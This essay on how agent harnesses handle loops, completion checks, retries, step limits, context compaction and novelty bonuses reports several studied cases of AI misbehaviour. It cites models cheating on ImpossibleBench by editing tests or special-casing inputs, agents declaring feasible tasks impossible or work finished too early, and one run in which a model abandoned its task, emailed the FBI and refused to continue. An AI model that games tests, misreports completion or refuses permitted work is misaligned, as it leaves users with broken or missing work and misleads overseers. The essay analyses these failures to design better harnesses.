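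In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed an order had arrived when it had not, and so failed to stock the machine. After a period without sales, it decided to close the business. The simulation had no way to close it, so the daily fee continued. The model concluded that someone was taking the money illegally and sent a simulated email to the FBI. When the harness told it to continue its mission, it replied that the business no longer existed and that the matter now belonged to law enforcement.

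The model had misjudged the delivery before it tried to stop, so the harness didn't cause the original mistake. But the reminder couldn't correct it, because each repetition was only an instruction to continue, with no indication that the business was still open or that the goods were on their way. A message with the current stock and the delivery date would have addressed the false belief. This was one run of a model from 2024, so it can't show how often such episodes happen, but it does show that a harness can keep an agent running without getting any useful work from it.

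Cheating is the more common worry in programming. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures it by taking programming tasks from existing benchmarks and changing the tests so that they contradict the written description. In one version, a test expects a slightly wrong value, and in another, two tests contradict each other. A solution that follows the description can't pass the tests, so a model's pass rate is also the rate at which it cheats.

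Among the tasks with slightly wrong tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of those from SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs. Models edited the tests, wrote code that recognised the test inputs, or changed how the program compared values so that a wrong answer counted as right. The last row of the database table lists these responses.

The experiment also tested letting the model flag the task for a human instead of submitting a solution. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and the rate for o3, an older OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%. The effect was smaller for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Most of the OpenAI models' cheating seems to have happened because the harness offered no acceptable alternative. A developer can prevent much of this cheating by adding one more way to finish, which takes far less work than trying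 to block every kind of cheating.

The remaining 9% still matters for a gate that runs thousands of times. The tasks are also unusual because their tests are wrong by design, whereas most failing tests in ordinary work point to a real fault. When more failures come from real faults, an agent needs the exit less often and has more chances to misuse it. The cheating rate on impossible tasks doesn't measure how often the same model would flag a task it could have solved.

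### Agents that give up too soon

An older benchmark, *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2023), measured that opposite error. It gave agents 812 tasks on working copies of several kinds of website, such as a shop and a forum. A small number were impossible, for example because the site didn't contain the information the user wanted. The instructions allowed agents to stop and declare a task unachievable.

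With this hint, GPT-4 wrongly declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. Zhou and colleagues then removed the hint and ran the tasks again.

| GPT-4's success rate | With the hint | Without the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible tasks | 8.63% | 13.02% |
| Impossible tasks | 77.78% | 44.44% |
| All tasks | 11.70% | 14.41% |

These percentages are out of 776 feasible tasks and 36 impossible ones. With the hint, GPT-4 identified 12 more impossible tasks but solved 34 fewer feasible ones, a net loss of 22. Without the hint, it still identified 16 of the impossible tasks.

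The balance depends on how many tasks are impossible. If u is that share, and a correct rejection counts as much as a completed task, the hint improves the total when

33.3u > 4.4(1 − u),

or when u is above about 12%. In *WebArena* it was 4.4%. A developer whose agent often works with missing files or broken servers could therefore gain from an exit that would hurt an agent with reliable tools.

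GPT-4's success rate on feasible tasks fell by only 4.4 percentage points, even though it rejected more than half of them, because it would have failed most of those anyway. A stronger agent would lose more. If it could solve 90% of the feasible tasks but gave up on half of them at random, it would solve only 45%. Current models may well be better at recognising which tasks are feasible, so the 2023 figures don't show how often they give up. The figures do show that one sentence in the instructions can shift an agent between attempting impossible tasks and giving up on feasible ones.

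### Choosing between endless work and false completion

The hint in *WebArena* and the exit in *ImpossibleBench* both let the agent give up on a task as impossible, but they had opposite effects, mostly because the tasks differed. Nearly all of the *WebArena* tasks were feasible, so the agent had many chances to give up wrongly, whereas all of the modified *ImpossibleBench* tasks were impossible, so every use of the exit was correct. In practice, a rule for when an agent may finish has to handle a mix of feasible and impossible tasks, and the developer rarely knows the proportions in advance.

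The consequences differ as well. If an agent works all night against a broken gate, the owner loses money and time but can see the failure in the bill. A false completion may do no harm until someone relies on the work. A user who reads the result straight away can easily correct it, but if an automatic process publishes the agent's code, the fault can reach every customer.

For that reason, it can be better to block the harmful action and leave the agent free to stop. "Never publish code that fails the tests" is a safety property, and a rule can enforce it by blocking the publishing command while the tests fail. The agent can still end its turn at any time and report the failure. A Stop hook that requires passing tests is meant to give the same protection, but it works by keeping the agent from finishing, so an agent that can't make the tests pass gets stuck.

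Claude Code has a milder form of this, a hook that runs when an agent marks an item on its task list as completed. In a team of several agents, it also runs when one of them ends its turn with tasks in progress. Anthropic's example is a script that runs the tests and refuses the mark if they fail. When the agent itself tries to mark the item, a refusal leaves the item open and returns the reason, but doesn't keep the turn going. The user then correctly sees an unfinished task with a failed test. The hook does little for an agent that stops too early, since nothing sends it back to work, so a developer may want to combine it with a Stop hook that blocks a few times and then lets the agent stop.

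The exit also needs a check, or agents will use it to avoid difficult work. When an agent reports that the database server is down, the gate can try to connect to the server, perhaps three times over a minute. If every attempt fails, the agent may stop with the status "blocked: test database unavailable". If one succeeds, the gate sends the agent back to work with the address that worked.

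## Step limits, retries and context summaries

Loop detectors and completion gates sometimes evaluate an agent's work incorrectly, so most harnesses also have cruder rules that only count what a run uses, such as steps, minutes, repeated requests and space in the model's context. These rules can cut off good work because they count useful and wasted steps the same way. Some also keep a fault going after its cause has disappeared.

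### Sharing 50 steps among three subtasks

A limit of 50 steps guarantees that a run ends, but it can stop the agent partway through a change. Suppose an agent is renaming a function that 30 files use and reaches the limit after updating 17 of them. The program, which worked before the run, is now broken. A harness can reduce this damage by reserving the last few steps for undoing unfinished changes and writing a report.

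An agent can also run out of steps before it starts some parts of a task. Suppose it has 50 steps for three independent subtasks: repairing a payment page (normally 30 steps), updating a list of software versions (12 steps) and correcting the user manual (6 steps). On some days the payment company's test server is down, and the agent can't finish the repair in any number of steps.

| Allowance | Repair takes 30 steps | Repair is impossible |
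|---|---|---|
| Shared, subtasks in order | All three done after 48 steps | The repair uses all 50 and the others never start |
| Fixed shares of 16, 17 and 17 | Repair cut off at 16, the others done | Repair cut off at 16, the others done |
| Fixed shares, with unused steps returned to the repair | All three done | Repair cut off at 32, the others done |

Under the shared allowance, an impossible repair uses up the steps that the other two subtasks need. Fixed shares prevent that, but they cut off a possible repair before it finishes and leave 16 steps unused. Returning the unused steps does best in both cases, but the repair then gets 32 steps and needs 30, so it fails if the agent spends more than two steps rereading its half-finished work. Running the short subtasks first would give the repair the same 32 steps without an interruption, but the developer would have to know which subtasks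 are short. The agent also can't safely leave the repair until last if the manual has to describe the repaired page.

AlexClaw, a small open-source agent, sets its time budget at about 300 seconds per planned step, which gives longer jobs more time. But a language model writes the plan, so the budget limits the run only if the model can't keep adding steps.

### What a timeout measures

*Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, recommends basing time limits on measurements. The developer picks an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and sets the limit at the time within which 99.9% of requests finish. That rate is sensible for a single request, but an agent that makes 200 independent requests has an 18% chance of at least one false timeout, so the harness shouldn't end a run because one request timed out.

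The effect of a time limit also depends on when its clock restarts. Claude Code had a fixed five-minute limit on each request, which aborted slow but healthy ones, including requests to models running on the user's own machine. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.101, on 10 April 2026. Three days later, version 2.1.105 introduced a limit that restarts whenever data arrives. After five minutes without data, the harness aborts the response and requests it again in a form that arrives all at once. The old limit would have aborted a response that took eight minutes to write, but the new one lets it finish if data keeps arriving.

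The new requests could hang for minutes when the service was unreachable, so version 2.1.110 capped them too, on 15 April. Anthropic removed the cap the next day because it "traded long waits for more outright failures during API overload".

### How retries multiply

Retrying is often right, since many faults last only a moment. The trouble starts when several parts of a system retry without knowing about each other. Suppose an agent calls `check_build()` while the build server is unreachable. The network library inside the tool makes three attempts before it reports an error. The harness runs a failed tool call up to three times, and the model, reading the final error, requests the call three times before it gives up:

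3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests.

If each of the 27 requests times out after 30 seconds, the agent spends 13.5 minutes on what appears in its context as three calls. A loop detector that reads the model's calls also counts three. Many settings specify the number of retries rather than attempts. With three retries after the first attempt, each of the three layers makes four attempts, for a total of 64 requests.

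The Amazon Builders' Library article describes the same effect in a stack of five services, where the load on a failing database rises 243-fold. It recommends retrying at only one layer. For an agent, the best layer depends on the error. The network library can resend a request after a dropped connection without involving the model, but only the model can correct a badly written date.

Web services make roughly this distinction in their error codes. A server error may disappear, but a client error means that the request itself is wrong and will fail again if resent unchanged. In a log that Kuro (2026) posted in *Claude model error after short use*, on Google's developer forum, an agent sent a 211,606-token prompt to a model with a 200,000-token limit, and the service returned a client error. The log has separate counters for "model retry" and "API retry", both at 1, but resending the same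 prompt will not help because it will still be too long.

### Counters that reset

Many harnesses stop after a number of consecutive failures and set the count back to zero after a success. This removes the upper bound on attempts. An agent that logs in successfully, fails to download a file and logs in again never has two failures in a row, so a limit of three never applies. If failures are random instead, each with probability q, the average number of attempts before k failures in a row is

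(1 − qᵏ) / (qᵏ(1 − q)).

With a limit of three consecutive failures, a run lasts an average of 14 attempts if the tool fails half the time and 155 if it fails a fifth of the time, though some runs last far longer.

A count that never resets does limit the total number of retries. In February 2026, after a security advisory about unbounded internal retries, OpenClaw capped its outer retry loop at 32 to 160 attempts, depending on the configuration. A run that reaches the cap returns a `retry_limit` error, so scripts can distinguish it from a successful run. But if a harness stopped at the third failure overall, a tool that fails a fifth of the time would end the run after 15 attempts on average, even if every retry succeeded. A harness can use both kinds of count, with a low limit on the one that resets to detect a broken tool and a much higher limit on the total to end the run.

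Amazon's software limits retries with a token bucket, a store of permits that refills over time. Each retry uses one permit, and when none are left, retries continue at a fixed slow rate. This protects the server from a flood of requests, but an agent can still retry forever.

### Metastable failures

Retries can also prolong a fault. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson and colleagues, 2021) describes a class of outages in which a temporary problem pushes a service into a bad state and its own behaviour keeps it there after the problem has gone. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) examines 22 such failures at 11 organisations, most of them from public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and engineers often had to turn away traffic before the service could recover.

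*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) uses a small simulation to show how retries can keep a server overloaded after a surge in requests ends. The server can handle 10 requests per second and normally receives 5. Clients wait five seconds for an answer and retry up to five times. For ten minutes they send 15 requests per second, then return to 5. The server doesn't recover in the remaining 30 minutes if its queue can hold 150 requests, but it does if the queue is limited to 35.

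With 150 requests in the queue, the last one waits about 15 seconds, so the client has timed out by the time the server reaches it. The server processes it anyway, and the client sends it again. If the client tries each request six times, 5 new requests per second can become 30, three times what the server can handle. With 35 requests in the queue, the last one waits only 3.5 seconds, so its answer arrives in time and the client doesn't retry. However, the server turns away more requests during the surge when the queue is shorter.

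The clients in this simulation had a retry limit, but the service still stayed stuck. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) also note in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that finite retries don't remove the problem. In their own model of a retry storm, waiting longer after each failure removed it. Serving original requests before retries worked even better, because it avoided the extra delay.

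### How far the analogy reaches

The theory applies directly when many agents share one service. During an overload, each user's agent is more likely to get an answer if it retries more, but the extra requests can prolong the overload for everyone. When Anthropic removed its retry cap, it helped users whose requests would otherwise have failed. The release notes don't mention the effect on the overloaded service.

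The resemblance to a metastable failure is looser for a single agent. Suppose the test server is down for a minute and the agent calls it ten times. When the server comes back, the context still contains ten failed calls and perhaps the model's conclusion that the server is unavailable, so the agent may keep repeating a bad call or avoid a server that now works. As in a metastable failure, the bad state outlasts its trigger. But while waiting longer between calls lets an overloaded server work through its queue, it doesn't change what is in the agent's context. The closest equivalent to turning away traffic is removing the failed calls from the context, and Gumaan's experiments with small models suggest replacing them with a description of the failure.

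Farahbakhsh and colleagues define these failures more broadly, without requiring overload. They trace them to components that each recover from a disturbance on their own but disturb one another in the process. In one incident at a gaming company, this kept the number of active servers oscillating. Compaction can produce a similar cycle. The harness shortens a context that has grown too long, and the agent then rereads files to recover what the summary left out, which lengthens the context again. The paper's method for proving that a system recovers is harder to apply to agents, because it assumes that each component reliably returns to a good state by itself, and developers can't assume that of a language model.

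### Summaries that leave out the failures

Suppose an agent tries to install a library in three ways, and each attempt fails and prints a long log. When the context reaches its threshold, the harness replaces the history with a summary that lists the finished work and ends with "Next: install the library". The summary is accurate but omits the three failed attempts. The agent repeats them, the logs fill the context again, and the harness produces much the same summary. A loop detector that keeps its own record outside the context can still miss the repetition if each round takes forty calls and the detector checks only the last thirty.

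A compaction loop can also come from lack of space. *i compacted myself five times* (2026), a blog post in the voice of an AI agent, advises adding up the standing instructions, the files the harness always loads and the summary. If the total is close to the compaction threshold, the agent will loop. Suppose the threshold is 160,000 tokens and these three items take up 150,000. Reading a 12,000-token file then triggers compaction at once. If the summary leaves out the file's contents, the agent has to read the file again, which triggers another compaction. Changing the summary style fixes this only if it frees enough room for the next piece of work.

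A single broad search can return far more text than the context window can hold. A user reported in *Agent repeatedly runs broad searches causing massive context overflow* (2026), issue 17448 in the google-gemini/gemini-cli repository, that a search for "Gmail" found 5,006 matches. Gemini CLI then prepared a message of 41.7 million tokens, when only about 905,000 would fit. If a harness recovers from such an overflow with a summary that doesn't mention the search, the agent may well run it again. Limiting the size of tool results would prevent a repeat overflow more reliably than improving the summary.

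SyFI TraceLab's *How many context compactions does a coding session undergo?*, from the University of Washington, found at least one compaction in 8.8% of 8,058 sessions, counting only drops in context of 64,000 tokens or more. The share was 4.4% for Claude sessions and 17.4% for Codex sessions. Among the Codex sessions with any compactions, the top 1%, or about five sessions, had roughly 37 or more. The counts don't distinguish sessions stuck in loops from long jobs that were going well.

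### OpenClaw's guard after compaction

The documentation for OpenClaw release 2026.5.7 describes a detector for loops that continue after the context is compacted. When a request overflowed the context, the harness compacted the history, retried, and checked the next three tool calls. If all three had the same tool, arguments and result, the harness treated the loop as unbroken and aborted the run with the error `compaction_loop_persisted`. The detector was on by default, even for users who had never configured loop detection.

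The guard required results to be identical to the last byte, so a running time printed in the output was enough to hide a loop, as with Crush's detector. The guard also missed the agent with three ways to install a library, because that agent's calls differed. Raising the `windowSize` setting from three wouldn't have helped, because the same number set both how many calls the guard watched and how many had to match. A developer could require five identical calls out of five, but not three out of ten.

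It could also stop a healthy agent, such as one that went back to checking a slow build right after compaction and read "running" three times.

OpenClaw has since retired the guard's settings and now relies on its simpler guard, which counts identical calls in a row. Because that guard ignores results, small variations in the output no longer hide a loop. Developers can also exempt tools that poll or wait, which protects the agent checking its build. But any different call resets the count, so this guard also misses an agent that cycles through three ways to install a library.

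### When compaction itself fails

The harness usually has to call a model to write a summary, and that call can fail too. Claude Code retried automatic compaction indefinitely after consecutive failures until Anthropic added a limit of three attempts. *Claude Code Source Leak* (2026), a commentary on the program's leaked source code, cites a code comment dated 10 March 2026 that recorded 1,279 sessions with at least 50 failures in a row, including one with 3,272. The bug wasted about 250,000 calls a day.

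Claude Code stops trying to compact automatically after the third failure. According to *Context Compaction*, another description of the program's internals, a user can reset the count by running `/compact`. Nobody is there to do that in an unattended run, so a session that keeps growing will eventually fill its context. Stopping that way is still much better than making 3,272 failed attempts, provided the harness reports why the run stopped.

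OpenClaw's developers ran into two other versions of the problem. A stalled compaction could deadlock the queues that handle a session's work, so BinHPdev added a time limit in pull request 16533 to OpenClaw's repository. A safeguard that cancelled compaction when a session had no messages to summarise could also repeat the cancellation in a loop, which lml2468 and jalehman fixed in *fix(compaction): break safeguard cancel loop for sessions with no summarizable messages* (pull request 42215).

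Developers can now build this kind of trap themselves. Since version 2.1.105, a Claude Code hook can block compaction. A developer might write one that blocks it until the agent has saved its notes. If the disk is full and the agent can't save anything, the hook will keep blocking compaction while the context runs out.

### Keeping the record somewhere else

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the underlying difficulty is that the harness must make an irreversible choice about what to discard before anyone knows what later steps will need. Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents therefore keeps every event in a log outside the context, and the harness can fetch any part of it, such as the events just before a particular action.

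A model can look up a forgotten failure in the log, but if its summary doesn't mention the three failed installations, it has no particular reason to look for them. A simple addition would be for the harness to keep a list of failed approaches and attach it to every summary. Short descriptions such as "installing from source failed because the compiler is missing" would be safer than copies of the failed commands, which a model might repeat.

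### Agents that stop because they expect to run out

A context limit can also change an agent's behaviour before the agent reaches it. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that some models show "context anxiety": they begin to wrap up their work as they approach what they believe is their limit. The agent may then declare the job finished even if it is wrong about the limit, or if the harness could have compacted the history and continued.

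The effect was strong enough in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that compaction, which keeps the same agent running on a shortened history, didn't solve it. Anthropic's engineers therefore used context resets, in which the harness ended the session and started a new agent with only a structured note on the state of the work and the next steps. This worked, but it used more tokens, added delay and made the harness more complicated. The effect was mostly absent in Claude Opus 4.5, so the engineers went back to one continuous session with automatic compaction.

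A context reset can also lead an agent to stop too early. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of earlier work at Anthropic, describes agents that attempted too much at once and ran out of context halfway, leaving broken and undocumented code. Later agents saw how much code already existed and declared the project complete. To address this, Anthropic's harness had a first agent break the specification into a list of tasks, which later agents worked through one feature at a time. Each new agent could then check the list instead of judging progress by the amount of code.

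Newer models seem to handle long runs better. In a July interview, Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Silas Alberti of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, called Claude Fable 5 the first Claude model he would trust to run overnight. This is a customer's endorsement on Anthropic's own website, and it is about general reliability rather than finishing early.

A step limit could also make an agent stop too early. The agent needs some warning to use its last few steps for a report, but a counter that shows "12 steps left" might prompt a model that tends to quit early to stop at once. The harness could hide the count until only the steps reserved for the report remain, and then ask for the report. However, the agent then couldn't plan around its step budget, and planning matters most when several subtasks share that budget.

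## Novelty bonuses and bans on repetition

Loop detectors and step limits act on an agent that may already be stuck. Developers can also try to prevent repetition with a novelty bonus (extra reward or priority for situations the agent has rarely seen) or a ban on going back. Both ideas come from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. A harness can apply them without training by scoring possible next actions and ranking unfamiliar ones higher.

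### Agents that explore too little

These rules respond to a real weakness. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, gave language models three search problems with a fixed number of queries:

- **Curve:** The model picks a number between 0 and 10 and learns the height of a hidden curve there. The curve has seven low hills and one high, narrow peak.
- **Tree:** The model uncovers rewards in a tree of 772 nodes. Some branches pay well early and then level off, while others start low and end high.
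- **Conditions:** The model sets 15 true-or-false variables and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. Eighty of these are copies of a single condition on four variables, so most of the score depends on setting those four correctly.

For comparison, the researchers wrote simple search programs of a few lines each. The program for the curve spreads 80% of its queries over the whole range and makes the rest near the best point found so far. The table shows average scores with 48 queries. The best possible score is 1.

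| Problem | GPT-5, one run | GPT-5, four separate runs of 12 queries | Simple program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Tree | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Conditions | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

Splitting the queries can't help a model that searches well, because a single run could make the same 48 queries. The large gain on the tree therefore means GPT-5 used its single run badly. The researchers examined a smaller model's runs in detail and found that it tended to choose a branch and follow it to the end, even when the branch was poor. Four fresh starts give a model like that four chances to choose a good branch.

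GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning effort, so it could probably have done better. But more reasoning doesn't reliably help. GPT-5-mini scored lower on all three problems with medium effort than with minimal effort. Some other models explore well. In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), agents had to search grid maps for a series of linked tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded every time.

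An agent can also find something useful and ignore it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), Engländer, Althammer and colleagues planted complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, the solution was a file called `solution.sh` in the agent's working directory. Agents came across it in 79–81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37–50%. On AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks such as managing email, the help text described a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". This text appeared in 97.5% of runs with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but the model used the command in 0.5%.

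When gpt-oss-120b found the file on Terminal-Bench, it used it 18% of the time with low reasoning effort and 46% with high effort, which suggests that inattention was a large part of the problem. Some agents may also have held back because using the file looked like cheating. A novelty bonus wouldn't fix inattention, because it would reward the agent for seeing the file even if the agent then ignored the contents.

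### Two ways to measure novelty

A count-based bonus gets smaller each time the agent returns to a state. With N(s) for the number of visits to state s, and β for the size of the bonus on the first visit, it is

β / √N(s).

If β is 0.1, the first visit earns 0.1, the fourth 0.05 and the hundredth 0.01.

The effect depends on which states count as the same, as with a loop detector's signatures. In the tree problem, every node further down a poor branch is new, so the agent receives the full bonus at each step as it follows that branch to the end. On the curve, 3.141 is a new point even if the agent has just tried 3.14. To make the agent try a different branch or hill, the developer would have to count visits to whole branches or regions, which requires knowing their boundaries.

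A prediction-error bonus avoids counting. A second model learns to predict what the agent will observe next, and the bonus is the size of its error. If the predictor gave the actual observation o a probability p(o), a common choice is

−log p(o).

In a familiar, predictable place, p(o) approaches 1 and the bonus approaches zero. The bonus therefore rewards the agent for going where the predictor still has something to learn, as long as the predictor can learn it.

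### The noisy-TV problem

Suppose an agent with a prediction-error bonus finds a television that switches to one of 32 channels at random whenever the agent presses a button. Even a perfect predictor can give each channel only a probability of 1/32, so the bonus, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability, is 5 on every press. Everything else becomes predictable and stops earning a bonus, so the agent stays at the television.

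This is the noisy-TV problem. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) shows that, in general, the bonus converges to the entropy of the next observation, a measure of its unpredictability, rather than to zero. Burda and colleagues put a noisy TV in a simulated maze to test this in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). They also pointed out that the environment doesn't have to be random, because a predictor that is too weak or sees only part of the situation makes errors that look the same as those caused by randomness. For example, a web server's log isn't random, but a predictor can't work out from an agent's context who will visit the site next.

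Researchers have known since 1991 that an agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck watching random noise, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). An early remedy was to reward a fall in the prediction error instead of the error itself, since predictions of pure noise don't keep improving. Another was to ignore anything the agent can't influence. That works for a television in the background but fails if the agent can change the channel. A coding agent can always produce noise itself, by running a command that prints a random number.

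Counting visits doesn't solve the problem either. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested a count-based bonus in a grid where some cells showed random content. The agent spent 54.6% of its time in the predictable part early in training and only 58.7% late in training. The bonus shrinks at the same rate for every cell, whether or not the agent can learn anything there.

### A log that always looks new

A detail in the text can also create a noisy TV for an agent with a count-based bonus. Suppose an agent can take 200 steps and earns 10 for finishing its task, which ends the run. It also gets a bonus with β = 0.1, and the harness treats each different text as a different state. The agent can read a log file that never changes, except that in one version of the example its first line shows the current time.

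| What the agent does | Log without the time | Log with the time |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes at once | about 10 | about 10 |
| Reads the log 200 times and never finishes | 2.7 | 20 |

Including the time in the state makes each reading of the log count as a first visit, so the agent gets the full 0.1 bonus every time instead of one that shrinks quickly with repeated visits. Reading the log therefore gives twice as much reward as doing the task.

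An agent with perfect timing would read the log 199 times and finish on the last step, for a total of 29.9. If the run has no step limit, there is no last step, and putting off the task can pay at every step. Reinforcement learning usually values a reward one step later at γ times its present value, with γ slightly below 1. One more reading before finishing is then worthwhile if

0.1 + 10γ > 10,

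or γ > 0.99. Above that value, the same comparison favours another reading every time, and the result is a livelock.

*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) reports a real learner avoiding its goal for a similar reason, though with a different bonus. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, a car in a valley must swing back and forth to gain enough speed to reach a flag on a hill. The researchers added a reward for being far from the bottom of the valley. The car climbed higher early in training but eventually learned to avoid the flag, because reaching it ended the episode and stopped the extra reward.

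As with a loop detector's signatures, the developer would have to strip out the time and every other such detail before counting. The same problem arises in a video game that displays the number of moves left. If a harness identifies situations by hashing the whole screen, walking into a wall registers as a new situation because the move counter has changed. The harness would keep rewarding the useless move and would treat every place the agent revisited as new.

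### What happens if an agent may never go back

The strictest version of the idea forbids the agent to enter any state twice. Mathematicians have studied a simple version of this rule, the growing self-avoiding walk. A walker on an endless square grid moves at random to a neighbouring point it has not visited, and the walk ends when no such point is left. The shortest way to get trapped takes seven steps, with the points numbered in the order of the visits:

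```
4 3 2
5 8 1
6 7
```

At point 8, the walker is stuck because it has already used all four neighbours. The move from 7 to 8 trapped it, though it could have turned right or gone down instead. A check only for whether the next state is new would have allowed that move, because 8 was a new point.

The walker traps itself after 71 steps on average. *Exactly-solvable self-trapping lattice walks. II. Lattices of arbitrary height* (2024) credits this result, which comes from simulations, to Hemmer and Hemmer (1984). Klotz and Sullivan (2022) proved in *Exactly-Solvable Self-Trapping Lattice Walks. Part I* that the average is 17 in a corridor two points wide. The 2024 paper estimates an average of 45.8 for a walker that starts in the corner of a quarter-plane. A walker that avoids its own trail as strongly as the model allows lasts about 178.5 steps on the full grid, so avoiding the trail delays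 the trap but does not prevent it.

A language model doesn't move at random, so these numbers don't predict how long an agent would last. The tighter spaces are probably the better comparison, because many tasks have dead ends. Suppose an agent has to find a setting in one of nine files, spread over three folders, and can move only between a folder and its contents. If it can never go back, it can open only one folder and one file, so it has a one-in-nine chance of finding the setting. Allowing it to go back lets it search every file in at most 24 moves, using each of the 12 connections twice.

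Software agents also return to earlier states to undo mistakes. An agent may edit a file, see the tests fail and restore the old version. The ban would forbid this repair and leave the broken edit in place. Counting the model's context as part of the state would allow the repair, but the context grows with every step, so no state would ever repeat and the ban would never apply.

Park and colleagues needed a way to tell this useful backtracking from wandering, and they based it on a classical result about exploring an unknown map. The best strategies use each connection at most twice, once in each direction. Their score looks only at the agent's moves since it last made progress, which means entering a new cell or completing a task whose requirements it had met. With V for the places it has used since then, E for the connections and m for the number of times it has used each one, the score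 is

(|E| − |V| + 1) + Σ max(m(e) − 2, 0) + Σ max(m(v) − 2, 0).

The first part counts closed loops, and the sums count each use after the second, so walking back out of a dead end adds nothing, while pacing the same corridor soon raises the score. Park and colleagues use the score to evaluate agents, but a harness could use it to trigger a warning. The harness would need a map of distinct places and a definition of progress, which are easy to get on a grid and much harder in a large codebase.

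### Repetition penalties on words

Developers can also discourage repetition while the model is writing. To choose each token, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to be chosen. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the score of every token that has already appeared. A frequency penalty subtracts more each time the token appears. These penalties can stop a model from repeating a sentence endlessly, but they also apply to text that the model has to repeat exactly.

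Suppose a model is copying a file path of 20 tokens, all of which have appeared before, and gives each correct token a probability of 99%. It will copy the whole path correctly 82% of the time. If the alternative tokens have not yet appeared in the text, a presence penalty of 1.5 divides the odds of each correct token by e^1.5, or about 4.5. The probability of each correct token then falls to 95.7%, and the chance of copying the whole path correctly falls to 41%.

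Many editing tools require the agent to quote the old text exactly before replacing it, so a slightly wrong copy makes the edit fail. Some software counts the tokens in the prompt when it applies a frequency penalty, so each failed attempt that stays in the context makes the correct text less likely on the next attempt. This rule against repetition would cause a series of slightly different failed edits.

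Qwen recommends a presence penalty between 0 and 2 for its Qwen3 models to reduce endless repetition, but warns that higher values can occasionally make the model mix languages and perform slightly worse. The mixing is plausibly because a word's translation consists of different tokens, which haven't been penalized yet. Gumaan's ban on writing a string that has already failed is narrower, since it leaves the individual words available for other uses.

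### Bonuses that cancel around a cycle

There is a kind of bonus that an agent can't collect by going in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell described it in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The developer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. A move from s to s′ then earns

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

If states A, B and C have potentials 0, 4 and 7 and γ is 1, moving from A to B earns 4 and moving from B to C earns 3. Going back from C to A earns −7, so the round trip earns 0 in total. When γ is below 1, a cycle of n steps from s back to s earns a total of (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s), which is never positive if the potentials aren't negative.

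Learners do find ways to collect reward by going in circles. In a 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle was rewarded for moving towards a goal but not penalised for moving away, so it learned to ride in a loop. With a potential-based reward, moving away would have cancelled the reward for moving closer.

Ng and colleagues proved that adding such a bonus never changes which behaviour is best. They also proved that, unless the developer knows more about the task, no other form has that guarantee except rescaling the reward. Other bonuses may be harmless in a particular case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

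The theorem doesn't cover visit-count bonuses, because they depend on how often the agent has been to a state, while a potential depends only on the state itself. The bonuses are also always positive, so an agent that goes from A to B to C and back to A collects three of them and loses nothing. The bonus shrinks with each visit to a state, but the total for a single state is roughly 2β√N after N visits, which has no upper limit.

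Lidayan and colleagues extended the theorem to potentials that depend on everything the agent has seen so far, such as the number of different states it has visited. Only a new state raises this number and earns a bonus. The extended guarantee holds late in training if the potential never falls and has an upper limit. In one test, an agent had 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. A bonus based on the number of different levers tried encouraged exploration at first, then faded, and the agent settled on the right lever. A bonus for variety in its last ten pulls never faded, and the agent kept switching away from the right lever.

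The log that includes the time breaks the condition because it can produce an unlimited number of different texts. The theorem also assumes an agent that plans for the total reward over a whole run, so a potential-based bonus doesn't prevent livelock in a harness that looks only one step ahead. Suppose a harness always picks the move with the highest immediate bonus, and the agent can move freely between A, B and C. From C, moving to B gives a bonus of −3 and moving to A gives −7, so the harness picks B. From B, it picks C, and the agent alternates between them forever.

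### Tests on language models in training

Researchers have tried several kinds of novelty reward while training language models, with mixed results. *CDE* (Dai, Song et al., 2025) first tried a count-based reward on mathematics problems. It turned each solution into a short hash, meant to be the same for similar solutions, and counted how often each hash occurred. Most solutions fell into the same few groups, so almost all of them looked old and the counts did little to identify new ones. The log has the opposite fault, because it makes everything look new.

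They then used a bonus for solutions to which the model itself had given a low probability. Nonsense also gets a low probability, so they capped the bonus at a fraction of the size of the task reward and reduced it during training. Scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose by about 3 points. A cap like this would also have protected the agent with the log, because if it never finished the task, its task reward and therefore its bonus would have been zero.

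In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026), agents answered questions that required looking up one fact in order to search for the next. One version earned a 0.1 reward bonus during training for retrieving a set of documents that no other attempt in the same batch had retrieved. With 64 attempts per question, this version solved 78 of 100 test questions at least once. The version without the bonus solved 81, and the untrained model 77.

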